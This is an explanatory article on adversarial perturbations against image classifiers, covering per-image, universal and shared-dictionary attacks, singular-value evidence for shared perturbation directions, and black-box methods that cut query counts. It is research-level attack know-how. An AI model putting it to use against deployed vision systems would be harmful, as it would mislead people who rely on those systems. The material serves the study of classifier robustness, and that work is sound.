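# Learning a shared linear subspace of adversarial perturbations

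## Perturbations for one image, for all images, and from a shared dictionary

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a class, such as "ostrich" or "submarine". The image x is a list of P numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has P = 150,528. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the class y. Training adjusts the network's weights until the loss is low on a large set of labelled images.

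An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that changes the classifier's answer when an attacker adds it to x. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers mostly measure its size with either the l2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), or the l∞ norm, also called the max norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. For perturbations meant to work on all images, a popular choice is an l∞ budget of 10/255, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021). This means no value moves by more than ten steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

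The fooling rate is the share of tested images whose predicted class changes. Some studies instead report the share that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The two figures are equal if the classifier was right about every image before the attack.

### One image at a time

A specific attack computes a fresh perturbation for each image. It resembles training in reverse: the network's weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the image so as to raise the loss. The tool for this is the gradient ∇ₓL, a list of P numbers giving, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

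δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every input value moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within the l∞ budget could raise the loss more.

They explain that such faint changes work mainly because there are so many of them. A linear classifier's score is w·x plus a constant, where w is a list of weights. If each of the n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the score changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on the change to each input stays the same as n grows, but the effect on the score keeps growing. With 150,528 inputs, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

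A neural network is only roughly linear, so a single big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original image back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can get using gradients alone. They treated both methods as attempts to maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget.

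PGD's extra steps make it succeed more often than FGSM. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) attacked classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an l∞ budget of 4/255. Against ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, FGSM succeeded 92.9% of the time and twenty-step PGD practically always. Against ViT-B, a vision transformer, FGSM succeeded 64.5% of the time and PGD 99.7%. Except at large budgets, random noise of the same size caused far fewer errors than the attacks did, even when Rossolini allowed 700,000 random tries per image.

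One image also has many different adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points around the same image and reached nearly the same loss each time, but the perturbations were nearly orthogonal to one another. They took this as a sign that a subspace misses some of the variety of adversarial perturbations. This is a reason to doubt any claim to have found all of them, but it matters less to an attacker, who needs only one working perturbation per image.

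### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who introduced the idea, set two conditions: δ must stay within the budget, and it must change the predicted class of at least a chosen share of natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Wherever the current δ fails, it computes the smallest extra push that would fool the classifier, adds that push to δ, and pulls the total back inside the budget. Many later methods raise the average loss directly, by gradient steps on batches of images:

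maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The only difference from a specific attack is the average. A single δ has to work for n images, whose gradients may point in quite different directions.

The original perturbations fooled six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of validation images, none of which were used to compute them. At the same budget of 10/255, the perturbations in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fooled five convolutional networks at rates of 92.9% to 98.4%. On one of these networks, VGG-16, the rate was 98.4%, up from 78.3% with the original method. The newer method slightly alters the network's weights and the training images at each step to make δ less effective, so the final δ depends less on the details of either.

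Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, derived δ from the network's weights alone, without using any images. The resulting perturbations fooled AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 92% to 94% of images. Fooling rates were lower for GoogLeNet (60.4%) and ResNet-152 (65.5%).

Universal perturbations take a long time to compute but almost none to apply. Zhang, Xu and colleagues timed four methods on VGG-16 and found that computing one perturbation took between 28 minutes and 2 hours 21 minutes. Attacking a new image then takes one addition, whereas an image-specific attack has to start again and compute gradients for every image.

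### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

Gradients are available only to an attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's internal weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the classifier's outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what they rely on. Score-based attacks use the class scores, decision-based attacks use only the predicted class, and transfer-based attacks use nothing from the target classifier. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on another classifier, the source, and tries it on the target.

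Plain image-specific attacks transfer poorly between models. Wang and colleagues ran iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random starting point, on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The perturbations succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50, but only 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer. One-step FGSM succeeded much less often on ResNet-50 (49.2%) but more often on VGG-16 (54.6%) and the vision transformer (11.9%). The likely reason is that repeated steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source model.

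Universal perturbations that Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed on VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 94.1% of images and the more distant ResNet-152 on 50.0%. Perturbations computed on ViT-B fooled five convolutional networks on 38% to 62% of images. The budgets and classifiers differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so we can't tell from these numbers which kind of attack transfers better. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, add that most published transfer results overstate the threat, because the source and target models were trained on the same images and classes, while a real attacker may not know the target's training images or its classes.

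*Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, which presents the shared-dictionary method LIMANS, starts from the premise that specific attacks work on their own classifier but struggle on others, while universal attacks succeed less often. Both claims now need qualifying. In white-box tests at 10/255, the best universal perturbations come within a few points of specific attacks, although PGD reaches that level with less than half the budget. Refined specific attacks also transfer much better than plain ones. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the variant GRA reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer. The case for an intermediate method therefore rests more on perturbation size, and on the work of starting afresh for each image, than on any general rule about transfer.

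### The dictionary

The middle way is to choose a few directions in advance and decide, for each image, only how much of each to use. Put M directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D with P rows, and write

δ = Dv = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_M d_M

The matrix D is the dictionary, its columns d₁ to d_M are the atoms, and v is the list of M coefficients for a given image. Both ADiL, the method from *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* (Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues, 2021), and LIMANS use this form.

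Both kinds of attack are special cases of the shared dictionary. If the dictionary has one atom and its coefficient is fixed at 1, δ equals d₁ for every image, which is a universal perturbation. If the dictionary is the P × P identity matrix, each atom changes one input value and δ = v, so the attacker can build any perturbation, which is a specific attack.

In an experiment on defending a network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used what amounts to a dictionary of one atom, with a coefficient that varied by image. They kept the direction of a universal perturbation fixed and chose, for each image, the smallest multiple of it that fooled the classifier.

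A general way to learn a dictionary is to change the universal objective in one place:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + Dvᵢ, yᵢ) over D and v₁, …, vₙ, subject to ‖Dvᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

All the images share D, and each has its own vᵢ. For a new image, D stays fixed and the attacker only has to find v. If M is 100, that means finding 100 numbers instead of 150,528.

The saving in computing time is smaller than those figures suggest. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to v is Dᵀ∇ₓL, so every white-box step still needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, as in PGD. A score-based attacker could gain more, because estimating a gradient by changing one unknown at a time and reading the scores takes about M queries per estimate with a dictionary and about P without one.

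### A four-pixel example

As an example, a greyscale image has four pixels, x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A linear classifier computes the score w·x − 0.5 with weights w = (2, 2, −4, 1), and outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Since w·x = 1.4, the score is 0.9 and the output is A. To change the output to B, a perturbation must lower the score by slightly more than 0.9, which the calculations below round to 0.9.

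The dictionary has two atoms. Atom d₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) changes the first two pixels by the same amount, and d₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) changes the last. A perturbation built from them has the form v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ = (v₁, v₁, 0, v₂) and gives a score of 0.9 + 4v₁ + v₂. Many pairs of coefficients make this score zero, such as v = (−0.225, 0). Of these pairs, v = (−0.2, −0.1) gives the smallest perturbation length, √(2v₁² + v₂²). The perturbed image is then (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), with a score of 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.

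An attacker who can use any perturbation would add −0.036·w, which points directly opposite to w. The table compares the results and does the same for the l∞ norm, where FGSM gives the best unrestricted perturbation.

| Norm | Smallest perturbation of any kind | Smallest from the two atoms |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | (−0.072, −0.072, 0.144, −0.036), size 0.18 | (−0.2, −0.2, 0, −0.1), size 0.30 |
| l∞ | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), size 0.10 | (−0.18, −0.18, 0, −0.18), size 0.18 |

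The dictionary makes the attack two-thirds larger in l2 and 80% larger in l∞, because neither atom changes the third pixel, which has the largest weight.

A second image, (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4), has a score of −0.9 and the answer B. The perturbation that flipped the first image lowers this one's score to −1.8, further from the boundary. The same two atoms can still flip it with coefficients of the opposite sign, (0.2, 0.1). No universal perturbation could flip both images, since it would have to lower the score by 0.9 and raise it by 0.9 at once.

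### Span, projection and singular vectors

The adversarial subspace is the span of the atoms, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Its dimension is M, or lower if some atom is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, the subspace is a plane inside the four-dimensional space of images.

The projection of a vector onto the span is the point of the span closest to it. Projecting w onto the plane of the two atoms gives (2, 2, 0, 1), which has length 3, while w has length 5. The ratio of these lengths, 5/3, equals the ratio of the two l2 sizes, 0.30 and 0.18, as it always does for a linear classifier. A badly chosen dictionary can fail altogether. If its only atom were (1, −1, 0, 0), the two changes would cancel in the score, the projection of w would have length zero, and no coefficient would alter the classifier's answer. For a neural network, the gradient at x replaces w, and the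 rule is accurate only to the extent that the network is linear between x and the perturbed image.

One way to look for good atoms is to compute specific perturbations for many images, scale each to length 1, stack them as the rows of a matrix A, and find the right singular vectors of A. For any direction u of length 1, the entries of Au measure how closely u lines up with each perturbation. The first right singular vector is the u that makes Au longest, and that length is the largest singular value. Each later one makes Au longest among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Yan and Tian apply the same idea to a network's own layers, to find the input direction that each layer stretches most.

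The first few singular values will be large and the rest small if the perturbations of different images share a few directions, but the values will fall off slowly if the perturbations are unrelated. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran such an analysis and, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues summarise it, concluded that a low-dimensional subspace contains a direction that leads roughly straight across the classifier's decision boundary for most images.

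## Whether perturbations of different images share a few directions

A small dictionary can work for many images only if the perturbations that fool a classifier on different images share directions. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a thousand ImageNet photographs could each need a perturbation orthogonal to all the others, and a dictionary of 100 atoms would then help with few of them. Researchers have mostly used singular values to test whether perturbations share directions.

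### The singular-value test

The test uses the matrix A introduced earlier, which holds one specific perturbation, scaled to length 1, for each of n images. Its transpose N has one perturbation per column and the same singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the shared directions are now the left singular vectors.

Every column has length 1, so the squared singular values add up to n. If all n perturbations are identical, σ₁ equals √n and the other singular values are zero, whereas if they are all orthogonal, every singular value is 1. Random directions are nearly orthogonal. For 1,000 of them in 150,528 dimensions, random-matrix theory puts the singular values between about 0.92 and 1.08. A singular value curve that starts much higher and drops fast is therefore a sign of shared directions.

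The squared length of a vector is its energy. The first m singular vectors capture this share of the perturbations' energy:

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / n

This share is also the average squared length that the perturbations keep when projected onto those m directions, and no other subspace of dimension m keeps more. If the share were 0.9 for m = 100, then combining 100 fixed directions, with 100 weights per image, would reproduce the perturbations with an average loss of a tenth of their squared length. Fast decay means the share gets close to 1 while m is still small.

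In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the test on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. For each image, they used the smallest perturbation that changes the network's predicted class. The shortest path to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle, so each column of N gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary near one image. The singular values of N fell quickly compared with the slow decline for a matrix of random vectors.

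A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so N has a single non-zero singular value. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that with L classes the directions span L − 1 dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet. They add that for a deep network the subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes. This is still tiny compared with the 150,528 input dimensions, but much larger than the number of atoms in a small dictionary.

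In the 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the subspace directly. They drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, scaled it to an l2 norm of 2,000 (about 4% of the norm of an average image), and added it to images that weren't used to compute the singular vectors. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them. Random vectors of the same norm from the whole image space fooled it on only 10%, and the universal perturbation from their algorithm fooled it on 85%.

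The 38% shows that the subspace is special, but it probably understates what a dictionary could do with the same 100 directions. The same random vector was used for every image, whereas a dictionary attack chooses the coefficients for each image. A random vector also points away from the nearest boundary as often as towards it, which a dictionary attack can avoid through its choice of coefficients.

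*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) offers a reason why perturbations of different images share directions. It reports that networks tie each class to particular directions in image space and respond to those directions in much the same way whatever else the image contains. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, a faint pattern of diamond stripes pushed images of other classes towards "frog". The paper also computes the singular vectors of stacked perturbations, as in the test above, and projects the images themselves onto them. The leading directions, which accounted for most of the perturbations, were also the ones the network needed to classify the images correctly. If a network uses the same directions to tell classes apart in every image, perturbations that confuse those classes will tend to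 use them too.

### One direction from 64 images

If the sharing is strong enough, the top singular vector of the perturbations should work as a universal perturbation alone. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* to build an attack called SVD-Universal. It runs a per-image attack on a small sample of images, scales the resulting perturbations to length 1, finds their top singular vector, and adds a multiple of that vector to every image. They tried three per-image attacks: the plain gradient, FGSM, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary.

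They used 64 ImageNet images, 0.13% of the validation set. The table gives the fooling rates at two perturbation sizes, 4% and 14.2% of the average image's l2 norm. The last row gives the rates for the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, run on the same 64 images.

| Universal perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular vector of gradients | 12%, 34% | 13%, 38% | 10%, 28% |
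| Top singular vector of FGSM perturbations | 10%, 31% | 10%, 30% | 9%, 24% |
| Top singular vector of DeepFool perturbations | 12%, 37% | 11%, 33% | 10%, 29% |
| Iterative algorithm | 11%, 36% | 11%, 31% | 9%, 28% |

SVD-Universal thus matches the iterative algorithm when both have only 64 images, but the iterative algorithm does much better with more. With 10,000 training images, it fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of validation images and VGG-19 on 84.5%, at an l2 norm of about 4% of the average image's. The two papers scale pixel values differently, so their relative norms aren't strictly comparable, but the top singular vector fools far fewer images even at a relative norm of 14.2%.

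Using more images doesn't close the gap. Kamath and colleagues got about the same rates from 128 and 1,024 images as from 64, and on CIFAR-10 a sample of 100 did about as well as one of 10,000. A few dozen images are evidently enough to find the leading direction, so the weakness is in relying on that direction alone.

Their theory points the same way. Let λ be the average squared cosine between the specific perturbations and the leading direction, which is the share of energy that this one direction captures. Pick a number c between 0 and √λ, and move every image along the leading direction by 1/c times the length of the longest specific perturbation. They prove that the fooling rate is then at least

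(fooling rate of the specific attack) − (1 − λ)/(1 − c²)

With λ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the universal attack loses at most 13 percentage points while using perturbations twice as long. With λ = 0.1, the guarantee allows a loss of at least 90 points, so it is almost useless. The proof assumes that any move with a large enough component along an image's own perturbation fools the classifier. It also bounds only the absolute value of the cosine, so some images may need a step forwards and others a step backwards. The result therefore applies to a dictionary of one atom whose coefficient can be positive or negative, and a fixed vector may do worse.

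A second theorem shows that the number of images needed to find the leading direction grows with 1/λ and log P, provided that this direction stands out clearly from the next one. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives another theoretical explanation of why the leading directions of stacked gradients contain successful perturbations.

Singular vectors of a different matrix do better with the same number of images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used 64 images to find the input direction that most disturbs the output of one of the network's hidden layers. Kamath and colleagues report a fooling rate above 40% for this method at an l∞ budget of 10/255, compared with 14% on VGG-19 for the iterative algorithm with 64 images. The method requires access to the hidden layers and a search for the best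 layer and norms.

### After adversarial training

Networks that resist attack may not have a shared subspace. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) computed one perturbation per class directly from a network's weights. To understand why these perturbations worked, they ran the singular-value test on FGSM perturbations, one for each test image in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

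For a standard network with two convolutional layers, the singular values fell quickly. A random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network, on average, on 36% of images that the researchers had not used to compute those vectors. Ordinary random perturbations fooled it on 8–10%. The class-wise perturbations also lined up closely with the first few singular vectors.

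The same test on an adversarially trained network gave a slower decay and a fooling rate of only 1.7%. The slower decay suggests that the perturbations of different images had less in common. The test scales every perturbation to length 1, so the decay doesn't depend on how large the perturbations had to be. The low fooling rate is weak evidence by itself, since adversarial training makes a network harder to fool with any perturbation.

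Gupta and colleagues also fitted a flat surface to the boundary between each pair of digits. The fit was good (a predicted R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in the standard network and for none in the adversarially trained network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, but they measured curvature close to individual points on the boundary, while the fit covers a whole boundary at once. Both results can be true, because a boundary can be nearly flat around each image and still be oriented differently from one image to the next. The smallest perturbations would then have little in common.

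The contrast comes from one small network and an easy dataset, so it may not hold for every adversarially trained classifier.

### Low rank within one image

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim about the structure of perturbations, that they are inherently low-rank. The idea comes from LoRA, a way of fine-tuning large language models that restricts the change in a weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices.

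Their theoretical argument runs as follows. Let f(x) be the list of C class scores and J(x) its Jacobian, the matrix whose C rows are the gradients of those scores with respect to the image. For a small perturbation,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

Let y be the current class and k the runner-up. To change the answer, the perturbation must close the gap m = f_y(x) − f_k(x). Write w for the difference between row k and row y of J(x). The condition becomes w·δ ≥ m, and the shortest δ that meets it is

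δ* = (m / ‖w‖²) w

The same calculation gave −0.036·w in the four-pixel example, where the gap was 0.9 and ‖w‖² was 25. Since w is a difference of two rows of J(x), δ* lies in the span of the rows, which has at most C dimensions. In a multi-step attack, the gradient at each step is also a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian at that point.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that perturbations of different images share directions. The Jacobian J(x) depends on x, so each image has its own span of at most C dimensions, and the spans of many images together could fill the whole space. The spans coincide if the classifier is linear, because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Even for a single image, the Jacobian changes at each step of the attack. PGD under an l∞ budget also takes the sign of the gradient, which generally moves the step out of the span.

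Liu and colleagues ran PGD and the C&W attack, which searches for a small successful perturbation, on 1,000 images per setting. The models were a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird. They measured how much each attack changed the singular values, averaged over colour channels. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200. When they rebuilt the C&W perturbations from the top 20% of singular values, the median l2 norm of the attack rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

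These appear to be the singular values of each image treated as a grid of pixels. Liu and colleagues average over colour channels, and to save memory they suggest storing each perturbation as two thin matrices per channel, one with the height of the image and one with its width. A low-rank perturbation in this sense has a simple pattern of rows and columns. Suppose one image's perturbation changes only the fifth row and another's changes only the ninth. Both grids have rank 1, but the two perturbations are at right angles, and a thousand rank-1 perturbations need not share any direction.

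On this measure, the changes clustered more tightly around zero for the adversarially trained network than for the standard ones. The paper attributes this to adversarial training making a network resist changes in the directions to which it is sensitive. The result concerns the pattern inside each perturbation rather than what perturbations have in common, so it doesn't contradict the MNIST test, which pointed to a larger shared subspace.

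### A shared search space for black-box attacks

The attack in the same paper is better evidence of sharing, because it learns one set of directions and reuses it for every image. The attacker has only black-box access to the target and prepares on a reference model, a different network whose gradients are available. The preparation has three steps:

1. Compute gradients for a set of auxiliary images on the reference model. The main experiments used 9,000 ImageNet images and DenseNet-121.
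2. Multiply each gradient by an attribution map, which marks the pixels that mattered most to the reference model's decision.
3. Train an autoencoder to compress the gradients into a much smaller code and rebuild both the plain and the masked versions from it.

Many black-box attacks estimate a gradient by adding random vectors to the image and measuring how the target's output changes. Liu and colleagues instead draw the random vectors from the autoencoder's small code space and use the decoder to turn them into full-size images. The rest of the attack is unchanged, but its queries now test directions that resemble real gradients.

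They added this step to three attacks that use only the predicted class. The table shows the median l2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation, without and with the learned directions (using attribution maps from GradCAM, one of four methods they tried).

| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-Opt | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
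| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, Stanford Cars | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

The learned directions reduced the number of queries HopSkipJump needed to bring accuracy on CUB-200 down to 66%, at an l2 budget of 2, from about 10,000 to fewer than 1,000. They also reduced the median perturbation of Bandits, an attack that has access to the class scores, from 11.18 to 2.73 on the same dataset.

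The auxiliary images do not have to resemble the ones under attack. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, directions learned from photographs of faces cut HopSkipJump's median from 1.81 to about 0.75, and those learned from ImageNet cut it to about 0.6. The reference model was also a different network from the target, so the directions must be shared to some extent between classifiers as well as between images. The method also helped against adversarially trained networks. On one trained with TRADES, the median fell from 2.95 to 0.88, so adversarial training had not removed all the shared structure that an attacker can use.

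The most relevant result for a linear dictionary is less encouraging. The decoder is a neural network, so the perturbations it produces aren't weighted sums of fixed atoms. Liu and colleagues also tried a linear version, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds leading directions much as the singular-value test does. They took the top 9,024 components of gradients from the same 9,000 images and the same reference model. The resulting attack did about as well as the ordinary one with no learned directions, and much worse than the autoencoder attack.

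This doesn't rule out a good linear dictionary. A space of 9,024 dimensions is far larger than the 100-dimensional subspace in the CaffeNet test, and a black-box attack that samples at random wastes queries on every unhelpful direction in that space. A few well-chosen directions might do better. But the successes in the table are evidence for a curved, learned search space, not a linear one.

### Energy captured and attacks that succeed

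The singular-value curve tests whether some small subspace holds most of the energy of the specific perturbations. This is easy to confuse with the claim that a dictionary attack depends on, which is that for most images, some perturbation inside the subspace and within the budget fools the classifier.

A perturbation can keep most of its energy and still fail to fool the network. Jetley and colleagues showed this on AlexNet by shrinking each input from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging it again before passing it to the network. This removes fine detail, much as a projection onto a smaller subspace would. The DeepFool perturbations of 2,000 test images kept 83% of their average length, and so roughly 70% of their energy, but their fooling rate dropped from 100% to 33%. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so even a modest loss can leave an image on its original side. Doubling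 the length of the remaining perturbations raised the rate to 77%, and making them five times as long raised it to 94%.

Conversely, a subspace that captures little energy may contain many successful attacks. If the boundary is flat and the subspace holds a share e of the energy of an image's smallest perturbation, the smallest successful perturbation inside the subspace is 1/√e times as long. The two atoms in the four-pixel example captured only 36% of the energy, and the attack still worked at 5/3 of the smallest perturbation's length. Real budgets often allow much larger increases in length. DeepFool's perturbations on AlexNet had an average l2 norm of 64, about a thirtieth of the 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed on the very similar CaffeNet. On a flat boundary, a subspace with about 0.1% of the energy would contain a successful perturbation within that budget. Boundaries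 aren't flat over such distances, so this is only a rough guide.

Each image also has many successful perturbations besides the smallest. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched for the shortest successful perturbation of each, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. They found 50 for every image and stopped there to save computing time. For a standard ResNet-50, perturbations of l2 length 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) cut accuracy to 1.9% along the first direction and to 10.5% along the tenth. At length 0.5, perturbations along any one of the first ten directions cut accuracy to zero.

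The tenth direction is orthogonal to the first, so a subspace orthogonal to the smallest perturbation can still contain one that works. These 50 directions belong to a single image, and the experiment doesn't show that other images share them. But they show a limit of the singular-value test, which uses only one perturbation per image when many others are nearly as short. If the singular values decay slowly, the chosen perturbations don't concentrate in a few directions, but the images might still share other successful perturbations.

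In a 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared two subspaces using LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10. They built the first from the leading singular vectors of a matrix of the smallest adversarial perturbations of individual images. The second contains directions along which the decision boundary curves around the images, so that a step either forwards or backwards reaches it. They found these directions by averaging second derivatives at the boundary near 100 training images and taking the leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from the second subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as their universal algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same length from the first subspace could not reach such rates, even though that subspace is constructed to capture as much of the perturbations' energy as possible.

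Attacking inside a subspace is the most direct way to test the second claim. Jetley and colleagues projected every gradient that DeepFool used onto a chosen set of singular vectors before taking the step. The attack succeeded with short perturbations where the subspace contained directions the network uses to classify images, and needed long ones in other subspaces. In the image-shrinking experiment, running DeepFool inside the reduced space also produced shorter successful perturbations than stretching the old ones did. An attacker who knows the subspace should therefore search inside it rather than compute an unrestricted perturbation and then project it.

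Singular vectors are the best directions for reproducing a given set of perturbations, but an attacker doesn't need to reproduce them. Learning D by raising the loss at x + Dv selects atoms (the columns of D) for their effect on the classifier, and the most effective atoms may capture little of the energy of any specific attack.

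## How much a perturbation confined to a small subspace can do

In the four-pixel example, restricting the attacker to two atoms made the smallest l2 perturbation two-thirds larger. We can use the same reasoning to calculate the increase for any subspace, and to find how much an attacker gains by learning the directions instead of choosing them at random.

### The projection formula

Take a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the class. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. Let V be the subspace the attacker can use and Πw the projection of w onto it. The rest of w is at right angles to V, so it contributes nothing when δ lies in V:

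w·δ = Πw·δ

The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that value when they point the same way. Within an l2 budget ε, the largest possible change in the score is therefore

ε‖Πw‖

The attacker gets it by moving a distance ε along Πw, forwards or backwards. To flip the answer, the change has to reach |f(x)|, so the smallest successful perturbation in V has length |f(x)|/‖Πw‖. Without the restriction, it has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. If e is the share of w's squared length that lies in V, the restriction multiplies the necessary budget by

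‖w‖ / ‖Πw‖ = 1/√e

For a dictionary D with linearly independent atoms, the best coefficients are proportional to (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀw. In the four-pixel example, Dᵀw is (4, 1) and the two atoms have squared lengths 2 and 1, so the coefficients are in the ratio 2 to 1, as in the solution v = (−0.2, −0.1).

### Random directions and learned ones

Suppose the attacker picks k directions at random in a space of d dimensions. Choosing a random subspace for a fixed w has the same effect as choosing a random w for a fixed subspace. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over its d coordinates, so k of them hold a share of k/d. The largest change in the score is then about

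ε‖w‖√(k/d)

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072. For a random subspace with k = 30, √(k/d) is 0.099, and the attacker needs about ten times the unrestricted budget. The exact factor varies, but it is between 9 and 12 for about two in three random subspaces. If the 30 directions instead hold 90% of w's squared length, the factor is 1/√0.9, and the attacker needs about 5% more than the unrestricted budget.

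| Subspace of the CIFAR-10 image space | Share of w's squared length | Budget, as a multiple of the unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random dimensions | 1% | 10.1 |
| 307 random dimensions | 10% | 3.2 |
| 2,765 random dimensions | 90% | 1.05 |
| 30 chosen dimensions that hold half of w | 50% | 1.41 |
| 30 chosen dimensions that hold nearly all of w | 90% | 1.05 |

Learning the directions is worthwhile because random directions would have to span nine-tenths of the dimensions of the image space to do as well as 30 good ones. A single linear classifier needs only one atom, pointing along its weight vector w, because its gradient lies along w at every image. A neural network's gradient differs from image to image, so the dictionary needs several atoms to work for all of them.

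Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the factor √(d/k) for linear classifiers with any number of classes, then extended it to curved decision boundaries. They measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, at the point where that radius is smallest. For k = d/100, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 500 times the length of the image's smallest adversarial perturbation. They couldn't measure the radius in thousands of dimensions, so they relied on two-dimensional slices of the boundary that looked nearly flat.

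Their direct test of the factor is more convincing. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace, searched it for the smallest successful perturbation, and divided its length by that of the smallest unrestricted one. At k = d/100, the formula predicts a ratio of 10. The averages were 10.4 for two ImageNet networks (VGG-F and VGG-19), 10.5 for LeNet on MNIST, and 11.0 for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The last case used about 31 of 3,072 dimensions, so it closely matches the worked example but uses a real network.

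A perturbation can grow tenfold and still be too faint to see. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 in the image. Adding a weighted sum of these words, invisible in the final picture, changed the network's output to "pineapple". *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* reports that SimBA, a black-box attack that changes randomly chosen coordinates, succeeded on ImageNet more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 coordinates. By the formula, that restriction makes the required perturbation 9.5 times larger.

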